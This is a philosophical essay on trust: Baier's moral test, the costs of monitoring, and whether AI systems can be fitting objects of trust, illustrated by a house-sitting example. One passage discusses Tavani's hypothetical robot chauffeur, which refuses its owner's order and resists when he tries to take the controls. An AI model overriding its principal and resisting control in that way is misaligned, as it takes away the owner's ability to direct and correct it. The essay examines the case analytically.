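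In Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, Bishop Myriel takes in a former convict, Jean Valjean, who steals his silver. When the police bring Valjean back, the bishop denies the theft, gives Valjean his candlesticks too, and tells him to use the money to become an honest man. No ordinary estimate of *p* could have justified this, and Simpson says the bishop went beyond what anyone could expect of him. The case may fall under Simpson's exception for trust after a betrayal. It also matters that the bishop was risking his own silver. If he had put Valjean in charge of an orphanage in the same spirit, the children would have borne the risk. Holton's shopkeeper may likewise risk her own takings, but she would need much better evidence before she risked her neighbours' savings.

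### What monitoring costs

Ruth could try to improve Sam's chances instead of estimating them more carefully. She might put a camera in the study, or ask her sister to call in every evening. Suppose such checks make her 10 worse off, in money and trouble, whether or not anything goes wrong. Success would then leave her only 10 better off and failure 190 worse off, so the threshold would rise to 0.95.

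On an ordinary stay, Sam fails so rarely that even perfect checks wouldn't be worth doing. On the winter stay, they would be worth doing only if they raised his chance of success from 84.3% to more than 95%. If they didn't improve his routine work, they would have to raise his success with surprises from 50% to about 86%. A camera might show him that the study was flooding, but not whether Ruth would want the envelopes opened.

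Simpson uses Jayadev and Bowles's term "guard labour" for the work of watching people and punishing those who don't comply. This work produces nothing itself, and he counts not needing it among the practical advantages of trust.

Monitoring also affects how people use their discretion. If Sam has to ask Ruth's sister before he does anything unusual, the sister makes the difficult decisions, and the safety of the letters depends on her judgement and on whether he can reach her. If he can decide for himself but expects her to review every decision afterwards, he may choose whatever is easiest to defend. It is easier to explain why he left a widow's letters sealed than why he opened them, even if opening them would have saved them. The university administrators who cut every department equally avoided blame in a similar way.

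Some precautions don't limit the trustee's discretion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two parents whose teenager is driving to a summer job. One buys extra insurance, while the other secretly follows in a second car. The insurance reduces the harm if something goes wrong, and buying it is compatible with trusting the teenager. The parent who follows is trying to make a betrayal less likely, and seems to have stopped trusting the teenager.

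If Ruth's letters are evidence in a business dispute, she can photograph them before she leaves, a precaution like the first parent's. If that reduces her possible loss from 180 to 80, the threshold falls to 0.8, and she can reasonably leave Sam in charge even for the winter. If her late husband wrote the letters, photographs will be little comfort and the threshold will hardly change.

Nobody has said exactly how much checking is too much. Ruth could glance at the letters when she gets home without showing that she distrusts Sam, and patients expect a hospital to supervise a newly qualified nurse. Arnon Keren suggests that a person who trusts you treats her reasons for trusting you as reasons against taking precautions. This would explain why secret surveillance offends a friend of twenty years more than supervision offends a new nurse, whom patients have few reasons to trust yet. Checking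 also seems most useful early on, when the truster can learn how the trustee handles surprises and give him more discretion as she does.

### Baier's moral test

A trusting relationship can benefit everyone in it and still be one that should end. Baier observed that conspiracy and exploitation thrive on trust just as fellowship does, and she thought that without justice a community held together by trust might be only "a group of mutual blackmailers and exploiters". She therefore wanted a way to tell when people should continue a trusting relationship.

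Baier worked out her test using the old-fashioned father who suspects that his wife wants to raise their children to reject his values. Suppose he also knows that he could leave her without money and take the children away if he caught her. Baier says that he can sensibly go on trusting her, while watching her more closely, as long as he is sure these penalties will deter her. He is relying on more than her fear, because she still has some goodwill and some sympathy with his aims. If he decided that only fear kept her to her duties, he would no longer trust her, and would be wise to leave her almost no discretion, because she could use it to thwart his plans or escape his control.

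His wife may be equally sensible. She has reason to keep his trust as long as she cares more about what his anger could destroy than about what she could gain by deceiving him. She may want to protect real affection between them, or little more than her income and physical safety. The marriage could continue like this for years, with each suspecting that the other would do harm if it were safe to do so.

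Under the decision model, if the wife's fear makes the chance 0.95 that she will bring up the children as her husband wants, and his threshold is 0.9, he is right to leave them with her. But Baier calls such a relationship "morally rotten". She first proposes that decent trust must be able to continue without threats against the trustee and without the trustee successfully hiding breaches of trust. She then generalises this by imagining that each party learns what the other is relying on. On this broader test, trust is morally bad to the extent that it depends on qualities that this knowledge would weaken.

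If the wife realises that her husband is counting on her fear, or on her failure to notice that he exploits her, she will probably start looking for ways to depend on him less. If he realises that she is counting on his gullibility, he will become less gullible. But if each relies on the other's love for the children, finding this out gives neither of them a reason to love the children less. Baier thinks the knowledge is more likely to strengthen their love, and that the same is true of professional pride.

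Generosity and good nature are harder to classify. People often don't mind others relying on these qualities, especially when they are mutual, but may mind very much if the generosity goes only one way. For example, a hospital might cut its nurses' pay because it expects that they won't abandon their patients, and it would probably prefer not to tell them that reason.

Baier defends her test against the charge that it turns every relationship into a contract. A contract sets out what each party will do for the other, but her test lets this stay vague. It requires only that the parties' reasons for depending on each other could still hold if they were known.

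#### Threats that work in the open

This test seems to work well for deception but less well for threats. Simpson points out that deceit and manipulation stop working once both parties recognize them, whereas a threat of force can keep working even when both know about it. The wife presumably already knows that she is afraid and that her husband relies on her fear. If she has no money and nowhere to go, knowing this may change nothing. The marriage would then pass Baier's general test, although it would fail her original proposal, which directly rules out dependence on threats.

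Baier partly foresaw this. She assumed that people normally have enough pride to resist when they find others using their fear, and admitted that otherwise "all sorts of horrendous forms of trust may pass my test". But even a proud woman may be unable to act on her resentment. It would be safer to treat the rule against threats as a separate requirement than to derive it from what happens when people learn the truth.

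Such a rule would still need exceptions. Baier accepts that people trust their fellow citizens not to commit open crimes partly because criminals fear punishment, and that this trust would be less stable without that fear. She also thinks it proper for the public not to know some of what its intelligence officers know. It seems acceptable to rely on someone's fear of a fair trial for assault, but not on their fear of destitution for disagreeing about a child's education. Baier's test alone cannot distinguish these cases, because the difference depends on whether the penalty is just.

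She lists other limits of her test. It covers two people at a time, although how far they can trust each other depends on everyone else they trust or distrust. It is little help in judging brief encounters, such as those in the library stacks, or trust between generations that never meet. And because some people tolerate being used much more readily than others, a marriage might pass the test with one wife and fail with another, even if their husbands treat them the same way.

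#### Unequal power

Trust can be decent even between unequals. Infants depend completely on their parents, and a good parent has nothing to hide about why the arrangement works. Baier thinks that to judge whether a form of trust is sensible and decent, we have to consider how much power each person has within it and what position each would be in without it.

The decision model measures gains and losses against what would happen if the truster entrusted nothing, and for some people that alternative is terrible. Suppose a seriously ill man can reach only one doctor, who is often drunk. Without treatment he will almost certainly die, so treatment might gain him 180, while a botched operation would leave him only 20 worse off. His threshold for entrusting is therefore 0.1. It is reasonable for him to entrust his life to a doctor with a one in five chance of saving it, but mainly because of his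 situation rather than because the doctor is reliable.

A powerful person can exploit this by making the alternatives worse. If the husband prevented his wife from earning money or keeping friends of her own, she would have more reason to entrust her welfare to him, even though he had become no more trustworthy.

Baier concludes that people with less power need to know when to distrust and when to be untrustworthy themselves. Slaveowners, for example, trusted slaves to cook their food, and she denies that betraying such trust must be even a little wrong. The philosopher Meena Krishnamurthy, drawing on the political writings of Martin Luther King Jr., argues that distrust can protect political minorities from tyranny. She defines distrust as a confident belief that others will not act justly, which does not require thinking that they wish anyone harm. King distrusted white moderates in this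 sense.

The mother still has obligations to her children, even if her husband has no right to expect her obedience. The injustice of his trust frees her only from some of what she owes him. Deceiving him may harm the children, for instance if he finds out and sends them away to school.

It is also unclear when people should use the test. Baier warns that trust is "a fragile plant, which may not endure inspection of its roots", even when the roots are healthy. A contented couple who spent an evening questioning each other's motives might trust each other less afterwards, even if they discovered nothing wrong. Baier suggests that it may be wiser to apply the test only where some distrust already exists, but she recognizes that this is a risky bet that one's society is just. A wife raised to believe that obedience comes naturally to women may feel no distrust, so one of her daughters may have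 to raise the question for her.

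## Whether trusting a machine is a category mistake

Suppose Ruth leaves her house in the care of an AI system instead of Sam. The system watches for leaks, answers her email, and can call a plumber and let him in. When the pipe bursts above the study, it has to decide whether to tell the plumber to open the wet envelopes. Ruth has left the system something she values and some discretion over how to look after it, so Baier's schema seems to fit, except that the trustee is not a person.

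Several philosophers think it makes no sense to ask whether Ruth should trust such a system. On their view the question is a category mistake, like asking whether the number seven is lazy. Seven isn't lazy, but it isn't hard-working either, because numbers are not the kind of thing that works. Their argument has this form:

1. Trust and distrust fit only the kind of thing that can have a certain feature, F.
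2. Machines are not that kind of thing.
3. So neither trust nor distrust fits a machine, and people can only rely on it or decline to.

The first premise is about which trust *fits*, and people can have trust that doesn't fit. A child can trust an imaginary friend, and Ruth can trust her home system if she believes it has F. On this argument, her trust would be possible but mistaken.

It is also not enough to show that machines lack F. Ruth should have distrusted the swindler because he lacked goodwill towards her. If a machine lacked goodwill in the same way, distrusting it would also be appropriate. The conclusion follows only if a machine can be neither kind nor callous towards Ruth.

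### Goodwill and responsibility

The 2019 guidelines from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI call for "trustworthy AI", and they apply the phrase to the technology itself as well as to the people and organisations behind it. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, objects to applying it to the technology. He sets out five conditions for trust: the truster has confidence in the trustee, thinks the trustee competent, is vulnerable to what the trustee does, may feel betrayed if things go wrong, and expects the trustee to act from a suitable motive. A self-driving car can satisfy the first three, since its passengers may be confident that it will get them home, it may drive well, and it could kill them, but Ryan thinks it fails the other two.

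If trust requires goodwill, the trustee must be favourably moved by the thought that someone is counting on it, as Jones held in 1996. Ryan argues that this requires feeling. Programmers can give a machine states that work like motives and make it display concern, but he thinks nothing matters to the machine. If trust instead requires the trustee to act from a sense of what it ought to do, the trustee must be able to bear blame, and Ryan denies that machines can. The remaining view is that trust is only a prediction of good behaviour. Machines can meet this standard, but Ryan says it describes reliance rather than trust.

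Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, reaches the same conclusion about diagnostic programs. His example is Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness and trusts the GP who has treated him for fifteen years. Hatherley considers two explanations of why this might be more than reliance. One is that the GP has the right motives, and the other is that she has an obligation to Brendan. He thinks a diagnostic program has neither. If it missed a disease and the patient died, people would blame the designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital. Even Hardin, whose self-interest account demands little of a trustee's character, wrote that he would not, in the usual sense, trust "a fully programmed automaton" built to serve his interests.

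Hatherley fears that if programs become better than doctors at diagnosis, doctors will have to defer to them, and patients will depend on a program they cannot trust for decisions they used to leave to a doctor they could trust. He admits that little would change if the program remained a tool like a stethoscope. Much also depends on what the doctor still decides. If Brendan's GP accepts the program's diagnosis but works out with him whether a treatment is worth its side effects, she still has plenty of discretion that he can trust her to use well.

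Feeling is harder to defend as F than the other feature is. Nora, the nurse who feels nothing for her patients but attends closely to them and keeps her word when nobody is watching, seems trustworthy. If she is, a lack of warm feeling cannot by itself disqualify a machine. Ryan could reply that Nora recognises Mr Hale's thirst as a reason to move his water, whereas a machine recognises nothing as a reason. That argument is better, but it depends on a claim about what machines can understand and care about, which needs its own defence.

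Ryan limits his claim to *narrow* AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, because in 2020 he regarded general AI as speculative. A present-day chatbot that drafts letters, writes software and discusses symptoms is hard to describe as narrow, but his reasons don't depend on how many tasks a system can perform. If a fraud detector cannot be an object of trust because it lacks feeling, the same is true of a chatbot that lacks feeling.

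Ryan's case about responsibility is partly a warning, because he worries that calling AI trustworthy will help companies shift the blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Ryan answers that a carmaker cannot excuse a crash by saying that the car made its own decision. His worry is a good reason to be careful with the word "trustworthy", but it doesn't show that machines could never be responsible. One party can be responsible without making another less so. When a tired lorry driver causes an accident, both he and the employer who made him work a double shift may be at fault.

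### The capacity to betray

Ryan also uses betrayal to argue that machines fall outside trust. He discusses a story by the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital quickly, so he tells Johnny to drive through a red light. Johnny refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers, and it resists when Tavani tries to take the controls. Tavani says he would feel let down, but that it would be unfair to accuse Johnny of betraying him, because its program left it no freedom to do anything else. Ryan concludes that only full moral agents can betray.

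The story is a poor test of this. If a human chauffeur had refused to run the light because he thought it too dangerous, Tavani might have been furious, but the chauffeur would not obviously have betrayed him either. A better test would be a chauffeur who promised to drive to the hospital but went to the pub instead. To decide whether a robot that did the same had betrayed anyone, we would have to ask whether it could make a promise or had any regard for Joanne. The capacity to betray therefore depends on motives or obligations, so it cannot be an independent reason for excluding machines.

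"Full" moral agency is also too high a standard for trust. The child with the letter is not a full moral agent, and his parents would not blame him as they would an adult, yet they trust him to bring the letter home.

### What people feel when machines fail

Ryan supports his claim about betrayal with everyday examples, saying that people feel disappointed when a computer won't start, a lift is out of order or a dog tears up the couch. This is a psychological claim, and people's reactions to machines are more social than his examples suggest. Psychologists have found that people apply social rules to machines and perceive personalities in them. In research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, most participants seemed untroubled by questions about how trustworthy an artificial agent was. People who accept such questions are apparently no more likely than others to hold the machine fully responsible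 for what it does. This counts a little against Ryan's fear that talk of trust shifts the blame.

Nguyen distinguishes two reactions to objects that fail, which Ryan's examples blur. If a shelf collapses, he is annoyed. If his car's steering fails or his phone starts scrolling at random, he reacts much more sharply, as climbers do when a rope fails. He also notices that people don't always feel betrayed when other people fail them. A mistake by the university payroll office might make him furious, but he would not call it a betrayal.

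One could measure the difference. Economists use the term *betrayal aversion* when people are more reluctant to risk a loss caused by another person's choice than one caused by chance. A researcher could ask Ruth for the lowest chance of success at which she would leave her letters with Sam, and then ask the same about the home system, with the same gains and losses. If she demanded 0.95 from Sam but only 0.9 from the system, the gap might show that she expected a failure by Sam to hurt more. If she demanded 0.95 from both, she might be treating the machine as something that could betray her, although she might simply be wary of new technology.

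Neither answer would settle whether such feelings fit a machine. Someone with a phobia of moths is really afraid of them, even though they are not dangerous. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has suggested that people can have "quasi-trust" in machines that appear to them as social beings, whatever the machines are really like. Ryan can accept that people have this attitude and still call it misplaced.

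Emotional cues make the mistake easy to understand. When Sam sounds worried about the letters, his voice is some evidence that he will take care of them, because worry usually causes both the tone and the care in people. The home system may produce the same tone because its designers found that customers liked it. If so, Ruth can reasonably infer care from Sam's tone but not from the machine's. Computer scientists call the tendency to attribute human thought to such programs the *ELIZA effect*, after an early chatbot. The cues can mislead her even if machines are capable of concern, since a system that cared about her letters might sound exactly like one that didn't.

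### Whether a trustworthy source must believe what it says

Pritchard looks for a feature that nearly every account of trust would require. He considers only trust in a source of information and proposes that a trustworthy informant must present what it says as something it believes. Liars fail this condition. If you found out someone had lied to you, you would feel betrayed even if what they told you happened to be true.

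Pritchard's more interesting case comes from Jennifer Lackey. A creationist science teacher teaches evolution very well because it is her job, but she believes none of it. Pritchard agrees that her pupils can and should rely on what she tells them, and he does not insist that she is a liar. But suppose her inspiring lessons led one pupil to give up the creationism he was raised with. Pritchard thinks this pupil would feel that she had betrayed his trust when he learned that she had only been giving the official line.

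Pritchard argues that generative AI, which produces text or images after training on huge amounts of human material, cannot meet this condition. In his view, it imitates thought and reasoning without understanding the words it produces, so it can neither believe nor disbelieve them, which makes it more like a thermometer than a liar. He acknowledges in a note that some researchers disagree about whether such systems understand anything, so his argument, like Ryan's, depends on a disputed view of what machines are.

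One can also question the condition. A court interpreter may translate testimony she doesn't believe, and nobody thinks this makes her untrustworthy. The teacher might similarly say that if the pupils trusted her with their education in biology, she looked after it well. Pritchard claims that his condition follows even from Hawley's account, because an informant is committed to the truth of what she asserts, but a teacher may instead be committed to teaching the accepted science. The pupil has a better complaint if he trusted her to tell him what she herself thought, as he might have if he had asked her after class whether evolution was true.

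These cases weaken Pritchard's condition. The interpreter doesn't believe the witness, but she believes she has translated him correctly, and the teacher believes she is reporting what biologists accept. A system with no beliefs at all would fail even this weaker condition.

A more serious limitation is that the condition covers only informants. Ruth wants the home system to save her letters, and it could do that without telling her anything. If it does report to her, Pritchard's condition applies to the report, but he would need to identify another feature to show that she cannot trust it with the letters. He leaves that general question open.

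### Reliable but not safe

Perhaps people should trust generative AI only in the way they trust a car or a parachute. Pritchard argues that generative AI does not deserve even this kind of trust, although its answers are usually accurate.

Pritchard distinguishes reliability from safety. A device is reliable, in his sense, if it is very likely to produce the result people want. The result is safe if it could not easily have failed to occur. A parachute might open 99% of the time but have a design flaw that makes it nearly fail whenever someone pulls the cord. It is reliable, but its opening is not safe, and Pritchard says that nobody should trust it. The same is true of a car that usually starts on winter mornings, but only barely.

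He argues that knowledge requires safety too. If you conclude from the enormous odds against your lottery ticket that it has lost, you are almost certainly right, but you don't know it, because only a few balls would have had to fall differently for you to be wrong. You can know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper, which takes great care to print the right numbers.

Pritchard then argues that the answers of generative AI are fragile. These systems sometimes invent facts and cite sources that do not exist, errors known as hallucinations. He dislikes the term because it suggests that the system is convinced of what it says, when it usually withdraws a false answer as soon as the user challenges it. The system is also unlike a mistaken expert, who was at least trying to get the answer right, or a deceiver, who would probably defend the lie. Pritchard adopts Johan Fredrikzon's description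 of the machine's state as "epistemic indifference". He adds that systems that describe pictures can get one image right and another badly wrong when people cannot see any difference between the two, though the research he cites dates from 2019, before today's chatbots.

He concludes that *trusting* generative AI cannot give anyone knowledge. A person who checks its answers against independent evidence can still learn a great deal from it.

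The parachute example is less persuasive than it seems. Most people would refuse to jump with that parachute, but a 1% chance of death is reason enough to refuse. Pritchard says skydivers carry a second parachute because it makes a fatal failure hard to bring about, not because the first is unreliable. Ordinary probability explains the practice equally well, since if each parachute fails once in a hundred jumps and the failures are independent, both will fail only once in ten thousand.

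We can separate the two ideas by combining his examples. Suppose a parachute fails only if a lottery machine, spun as the skydiver jumps, draws one particular set of numbers, at odds of one in many millions. Only a few balls would have to fall differently for her to die, so by Pritchard's standard the parachute's opening is fragile. Yet she would be sensible to trust it over any ordinary parachute. Safety may well be necessary for knowledge, and she may not strictly *know* that the parachute will open, but safety does not seem necessary for trusting a device.

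Near failures also matter because a parachute that barely opened on every test jump probably won't match its record in colder weather or after the cord has worn a little. The skydiver should put the chance that it opens on her own jump below 99%, much as Ruth should have expected less of Sam than his record on uneventful stays suggested. This version of the worry applies to AI, because a system may have a high average on common questions while the person using it wants to know about a rare disease.

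Indifference to the truth does not explain the unsafety either. A thermometer is also indifferent to the truth, yet a good one could not easily give the wrong temperature. A chatbot's answers are unsafe to the extent that it could easily produce false ones, whatever the cause, and this varies from question to question. It could hardly get the capital of France wrong, but it might easily invent a reference in an obscure field. Pritchard can reply that users often cannot tell which questions a chatbot could easily get wrong. This supports his advice to check, but it does not show that every answer is unsafe.

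Pritchard limits both arguments to generative AI and leaves open whether later systems could overcome them. He doubts that agentic AI, which carries out tasks as well as producing answers, will be different, since people usually describe it as an extension of generative AI. Ruth's home system would be agentic. If it invented a plumber, the unanswered phone call would presumably expose the error. Pritchard accepts that independent checks can make a person's beliefs safe, so he should allow that a machine might become a safe source by running sufficiently independent checks of its own.

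### Trust as not questioning

Nguyen replies that not every kind of trust needs a trustee with F. People can take the same unquestioning attitude towards a machine as towards a rope or firm ground. If you trust a rope in this way, you are disposed to accept immediately that it will hold and to resist reopening the question. The attitude can survive an occasional doubt. If you find that a friend got one piece of film trivia wrong, you may still accept everything else she says about films.

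The opposite attitude, active questioning, is a form of distrust. Nguyen also allows for a neutral attitude, which he has towards most hiking paths. In this sense people can trust or distrust machines, contrary to the category-mistake argument.

Nguyen and his spouse share a shopping list on their phones. In the shop, he buys whatever is on it without asking who added an item or whether they made a mistake. He compares this to acting on a memory. Whether people take this attitude toward AI matters a great deal, since one lawyer may check every case a chatbot cites and another may paste the citations straight into a document.

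Unquestioning trust can be foolish. Nguyen describes a new kind of gullibility in people who make each new technology part of their thinking without considering how it might change them. A search engine's owners can alter how it ranks results, and users who don't question the ranking will attend to different things without knowing why. Similarly, the company behind Ruth's home system could change the system's rule about whom to let into the house, and she might not notice until a stranger had been in the study. Unquestioning trust fits a machine only if its failures are rare and minor enough to leave unmonitored. When Pritchard tells users to check AI's output, he is in effect advising against such trust.

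Nguyen offers this attitude as a second form of trust, alongside the form that requires goodwill or commitment. Ryan and Hatherley could therefore accept his account and reply that they meant the other form. But the category-mistake argument would then show only that one form of trust doesn't fit machines, and they could no longer conclude that people merely rely on machines.

### Choosing which concept to use

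Even if the remaining dispute is only about the word "trust", people can sometimes choose what a word should cover, and have reasons for their choice. In 2006, for example, astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Philosophers call this *conceptual engineering*. Applied to machines, it means asking whether we would be better off with a concept of trust that covers only agents or with a wider one, instead of asking what "trust" really means.

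A useful concept of trust should distinguish trust from reliance, help explain why people cooperate, account for the feelings that follow when trust fails, and allow for distrust. Both the narrow and the wide concept can do all this. We can use the narrow one to judge whether someone may respond to our dependence, and the wide one to recognize when we have stopped checking. If everyone used the same concept and knew what it meant, it would be hard to say which was better.

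In practice people mix the two senses of trust. They may say they trust a chatbot, meaning only that they don't check it, and then half expect it to have their interests at heart. Ryan's worry about misplaced trust is strongest here. One remedy is to stop using the word "trust" for machines. Another is to teach people that trust in a machine implies no goodwill, though they might well keep the old associations.

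The wider concept of trust allows people to distrust machines, an advantage that critics of trust in AI often overlook. If trusting a machine is a category mistake, so is distrusting one. Someone who objected to a system that a large company had forced on her could then say that she preferred not to rely on it, but not that she distrusted it. Openly distrusting the system might also press the company to build a better one, much as parents hope that trusting a careless teenager will improve him.

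This advantage is real but fairly small, because she can still call the system dangerous or dishonestly marketed, and she can distrust the company. The argument also shows only that resenting a machine would be useful. That doesn't make the resentment fitting, just as nobody can trust a person simply because trusting would be convenient. Usefulness can give us a reason to adopt a word, but it can't give the machine motives that would justify resenting it.

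### Firms, animals and what trust is for

People also trust airlines, hospitals and governments, which are not human beings. Jeff Buechner and Tavani argue that trust can extend over a network of people, organisations and machines, such as the one behind an eBay auction. They compare this to a passenger resenting an airline for bad service without resenting any particular employee.

Ryan uses this example against them, arguing that a passenger who trusts the airline as a whole does not necessarily trust each of its parts, human or artificial. Likewise, a buyer on eBay trusts the company or the people in it, but only relies on the software that recommends products. Ryan is right that a machine does not become a fitting object of trust merely because it belongs to an organisation that is one.

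But the comparison creates a difficulty for his claim about feeling. An airline has no feelings, so if trust fits the airline itself, F cannot be the capacity to feel. Ryan mentions the view that trust in an organisation is really a complicated form of trust in its members, in which case F could still be feeling. That view is less plausible when an airline owes you a refund from ten years ago, because everyone who dealt with your booking may have left since then.

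In *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, Al (2023) defends the category-mistake argument against three replies: that some people do experience trust in AI, that we already trust animals and institutions, and that human trust is the wrong standard for such a different relationship. Drawing on Jones and Simpson, he answers that trust and trustworthiness help people overcome the vulnerability of depending on others, but only if the trustee can respond to trust. He argues that animals and institutions could respond in this way, but narrow AI cannot. In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Al applies the point to ordinary habits such as navigating with Google Maps, arguing that using a system every day without knowing how it works does not mean that we have begun to trust it.

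Nguyen recounts a thought experiment from Jones that helps explain why responsiveness might matter so much. It describes a world whose inhabitants are moral, rational and completely open with one another, but never treat the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason to act. They would be safe and could predict one another, but they could not directly enlist one another's help in their own plans, as trust allows people to do.

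Al's argument has an advantage over Ryan's, since it explains why an airline should count as something we can trust even though it feels nothing. The airline can respond to a passenger's complaint because somebody in its offices can understand the complaint and change how the company treats him. Al and Ryan seem to disagree about animals. Ryan's example of the torn couch is meant to show that dogs can only disappoint us, but a guide dog that holds its owner back from a busy road seems to respond to her dependence on it, even if it has no idea of an obligation.

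The appeal to function is not decisive, however, because trust may have more than one function. Nguyen thinks that trust extends what we can do by drawing other people and things into our activity, and a shared shopping list does this quite well. Al needs to show that the function that matters most is coping with dependence through another's response, and that machines cannot respond. The second claim is harder to defend for a modern AI system than for a program that only recommends films. If Ruth tells a modern system that her husband wrote the letters, it may well change its instructions to the plumber. Al could say that the system has responded to her words but not to her trust, since it does not treat her dependence as a reason. That may be true, but her description of the letters would still have changed what happened to them, which is part of what she wanted from a trustee.

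Suppose an airline replaced all its staff with software, including those who handle complaints, and refunds arrived as before. If Al is right that trust needs a response, and software cannot give one, passengers could only rely on the airline and no longer trust it, even though it still owed them the same things. Someone who tied trust to commitments might say nothing important had changed, as long as the company remained bound by its promises.

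## Whether a machine can understand or care about what it looks after

Suppose Ruth's home system does change its instructions to the plumber once it knows who wrote the letters. If Sam did the same, we would assume that he had grasped why she keeps them, that this would guide him for the rest of the evening, and that he would be sorry if the ink ran. In people these things usually go together. In a machine they may not, so it is better to ask about them separately:

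1. Can the system say why a thing matters, and apply those reasons to a case nobody mentioned?
2. Do those reasons guide what it does?
3. Does anything matter to the system itself?

A machine could explain a person's reasons without acting on them, or act on them without caring about the outcome. A chatbot might explain well why a house-sitter should leave a friend's confidential letters sealed. The same model, running Ruth's house with an instruction to limit water damage, might have the plumber open every envelope. People can show a similar gap, as the swindler did by understanding Ruth's reasons and using them against her. A system could also check every step against Ruth's reasons, and drop the steps that conflict with them, without caring how things turned out.

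Some philosophers would reject separating these questions. They think that a being to which nothing matters cannot understand anything, so if nothing matters to a machine, it cannot understand what it looks after.

### Haugeland's argument

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in a 1979 essay that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". *Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin, 2025) applies that essay to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots.

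Haugeland thought that understanding a sentence requires placing it in a larger whole. A chess move makes sense only in view of the rules and the moves before it. "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet" makes sense to people who know that the coat was wet and why someone might leave a wet coat there. Readers of a detective novel have to keep several possible endings in mind, because these affect which details they should notice. Computers in 1979 were poor at most of this. Lemelin grants that current models seem to manage all of it, and reports that ChatGPT explained the raincoat sentence correctly. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two long-standing critics who helped run the best-known test of such sentences, have conceded that language models beat it.

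Haugeland also held that understanding requires something of the reader. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of course notes, explains the point through guilt, shame and embarrassment. Someone who translates a story about an embarrassing incident into German has to see what was embarrassing about it, and a dictionary will not tell her. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Much ordinary talk makes sense only to someone who grasps how events can raise or lower a person in her own eyes.
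2. Only a being that cares who it is can grasp this.
3. Computers have no personality, so nothing can matter to them.
4. So computers do not understand ordinary talk.

The swindler is consistent with the second premise. Haugeland holds that anything that understands must care about something, but not necessarily about the person it is dealing with. The swindler doesn't care about Ruth, but he has a life of his own that could go badly, and he knows what it is to lose something. So even if the argument works, a machine that met Haugeland's condition might still swindle the person it looks after.

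A better objection is that language models now explain embarrassing stories rather well. Lemelin answers by distinguishing two pictures of understanding. On the *additive* picture, people and machines share the same basic ability to interpret a text, and people have something extra, such as a sense of self. On the *transformative* picture, which he attributes to Haugeland, caring changes the ability itself, so people and models do different things with a text. Lemelin thinks reading is therefore unlike flying, despite the common comparison with aeroplanes, which really fly even though they don't flap their wings. In his view, a model does a different kind of thing from a person who reads, even when it produces the same words.

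This may be correct, but it makes the argument less useful to Ruth. If two sitters would treat her letters identically in every possible flood, she has little reason to care that only one of them was truly reading. Lemelin needs a difference that would eventually show, and he suggests one. For Haugeland, caring includes taking responsibility, and the best example is a scientist willing to give up the whole framework of her discipline if it stops working, even though her professional identity depends on it. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), another paper that draws on Martin Heidegger, makes the more definite claim that AI systems without care cannot question whether optimisation is appropriate or challenge their own goals.

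If machines have this limitation, it is a real weakness in a trustee. A sitter told not to move the box has to notice when the instruction no longer serves its purpose. But Ruth wants only a little of this questioning. The archivist who sent copies of her letters to a university had also questioned the goal she gave him. A house-sitter is accountable to Ruth, unlike Haugeland's revolutionary scientist, who is accountable to the truth about nature.

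### Reckoning and judgment

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. His *Reckoning and Judgment* distinguishes two kinds of intelligence: *reckoning*, the calculating ability at which computers excel, and *judgment*, which is "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and suited to the situation. Smith expected reckoning to change the world but saw nothing in AI that came close to judgment.

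His argument is easiest to follow through an example that Keer (2022) quotes in *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*. You tell a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in its slot. Just before it does so, a trickster swaps your stick for his own, and the computer copies the file to his. Smith's complaint is not that the computer was fooled, as anybody might have been. It had no way of distinguishing your stick from *whatever is in the slot*, so from its side there was no mistake to make. The premises seem to be these:

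1. To think about a particular thing, a system must be able to distinguish the thing from its own description of it, and must let the thing settle the matter when the two disagree.
2. It can do this only if getting the thing right matters to it.
3. Nothing matters to the computers we have.
4. So they reckon and do not judge.

The first premise describes something Ruth needs. If the plumber carries her box out to the van and leaves a similar one in the study, she wants a sitter who, on learning of the swap, would realise he had been drying the wrong letters. A simple program that protects "the box in the study" could not realise this. A current system with cameras and a memory might do better, because it could compare the two boxes and ask the plumber which one he moved. It may not be tracking the box in the full sense Smith had in mind, but the USB stick example no longer shows that it isn't.

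Most of the argument therefore rests on the second premise. Smith held that a system must distinguish right from wrong and "must care about the difference". This is plausible for people, who check their work because they would hate to be wrong, but it is less clear why checking requires caring. A system might compare its records with the world a thousand times an hour because its designers built it to. Smith could reply that such a system would be correcting errors only by our standards, not its own. Keer finds it hard to tell how much of Smith's account describes a specific mechanism and how much is a sketch to be filled in later. That uncertainty matters most here, because Smith uses the word "care" where he would need to describe a mechanism.

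Smith wrote his book on the subject in 2019, before chatbots were in wide use. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a friend of his, argues that its argument still holds. She writes that chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires but, in her view, have no self for which anything is at stake. She shares Smith's fear that people will use reckoning systems where a situation calls for judgment. One can share this fear without accepting his second premise, because such systems sometimes fail in unfamiliar cases and their fluency hides this.

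### Agents without a unified self

Joyce Chai, a computer scientist, and Peter Railton, a philosopher, begin from action instead of reading. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), their working paper updated in July 2026, lists seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees. These are representing its surroundings, having goals, forming expectations about the value of its options, choosing between them, planning, learning from unexpected results, and doing all this more or less independently. A sponge larva has a little of this, since it can swim towards light and find a place to settle on a reef. So does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. Agents built on language models have a good deal more.

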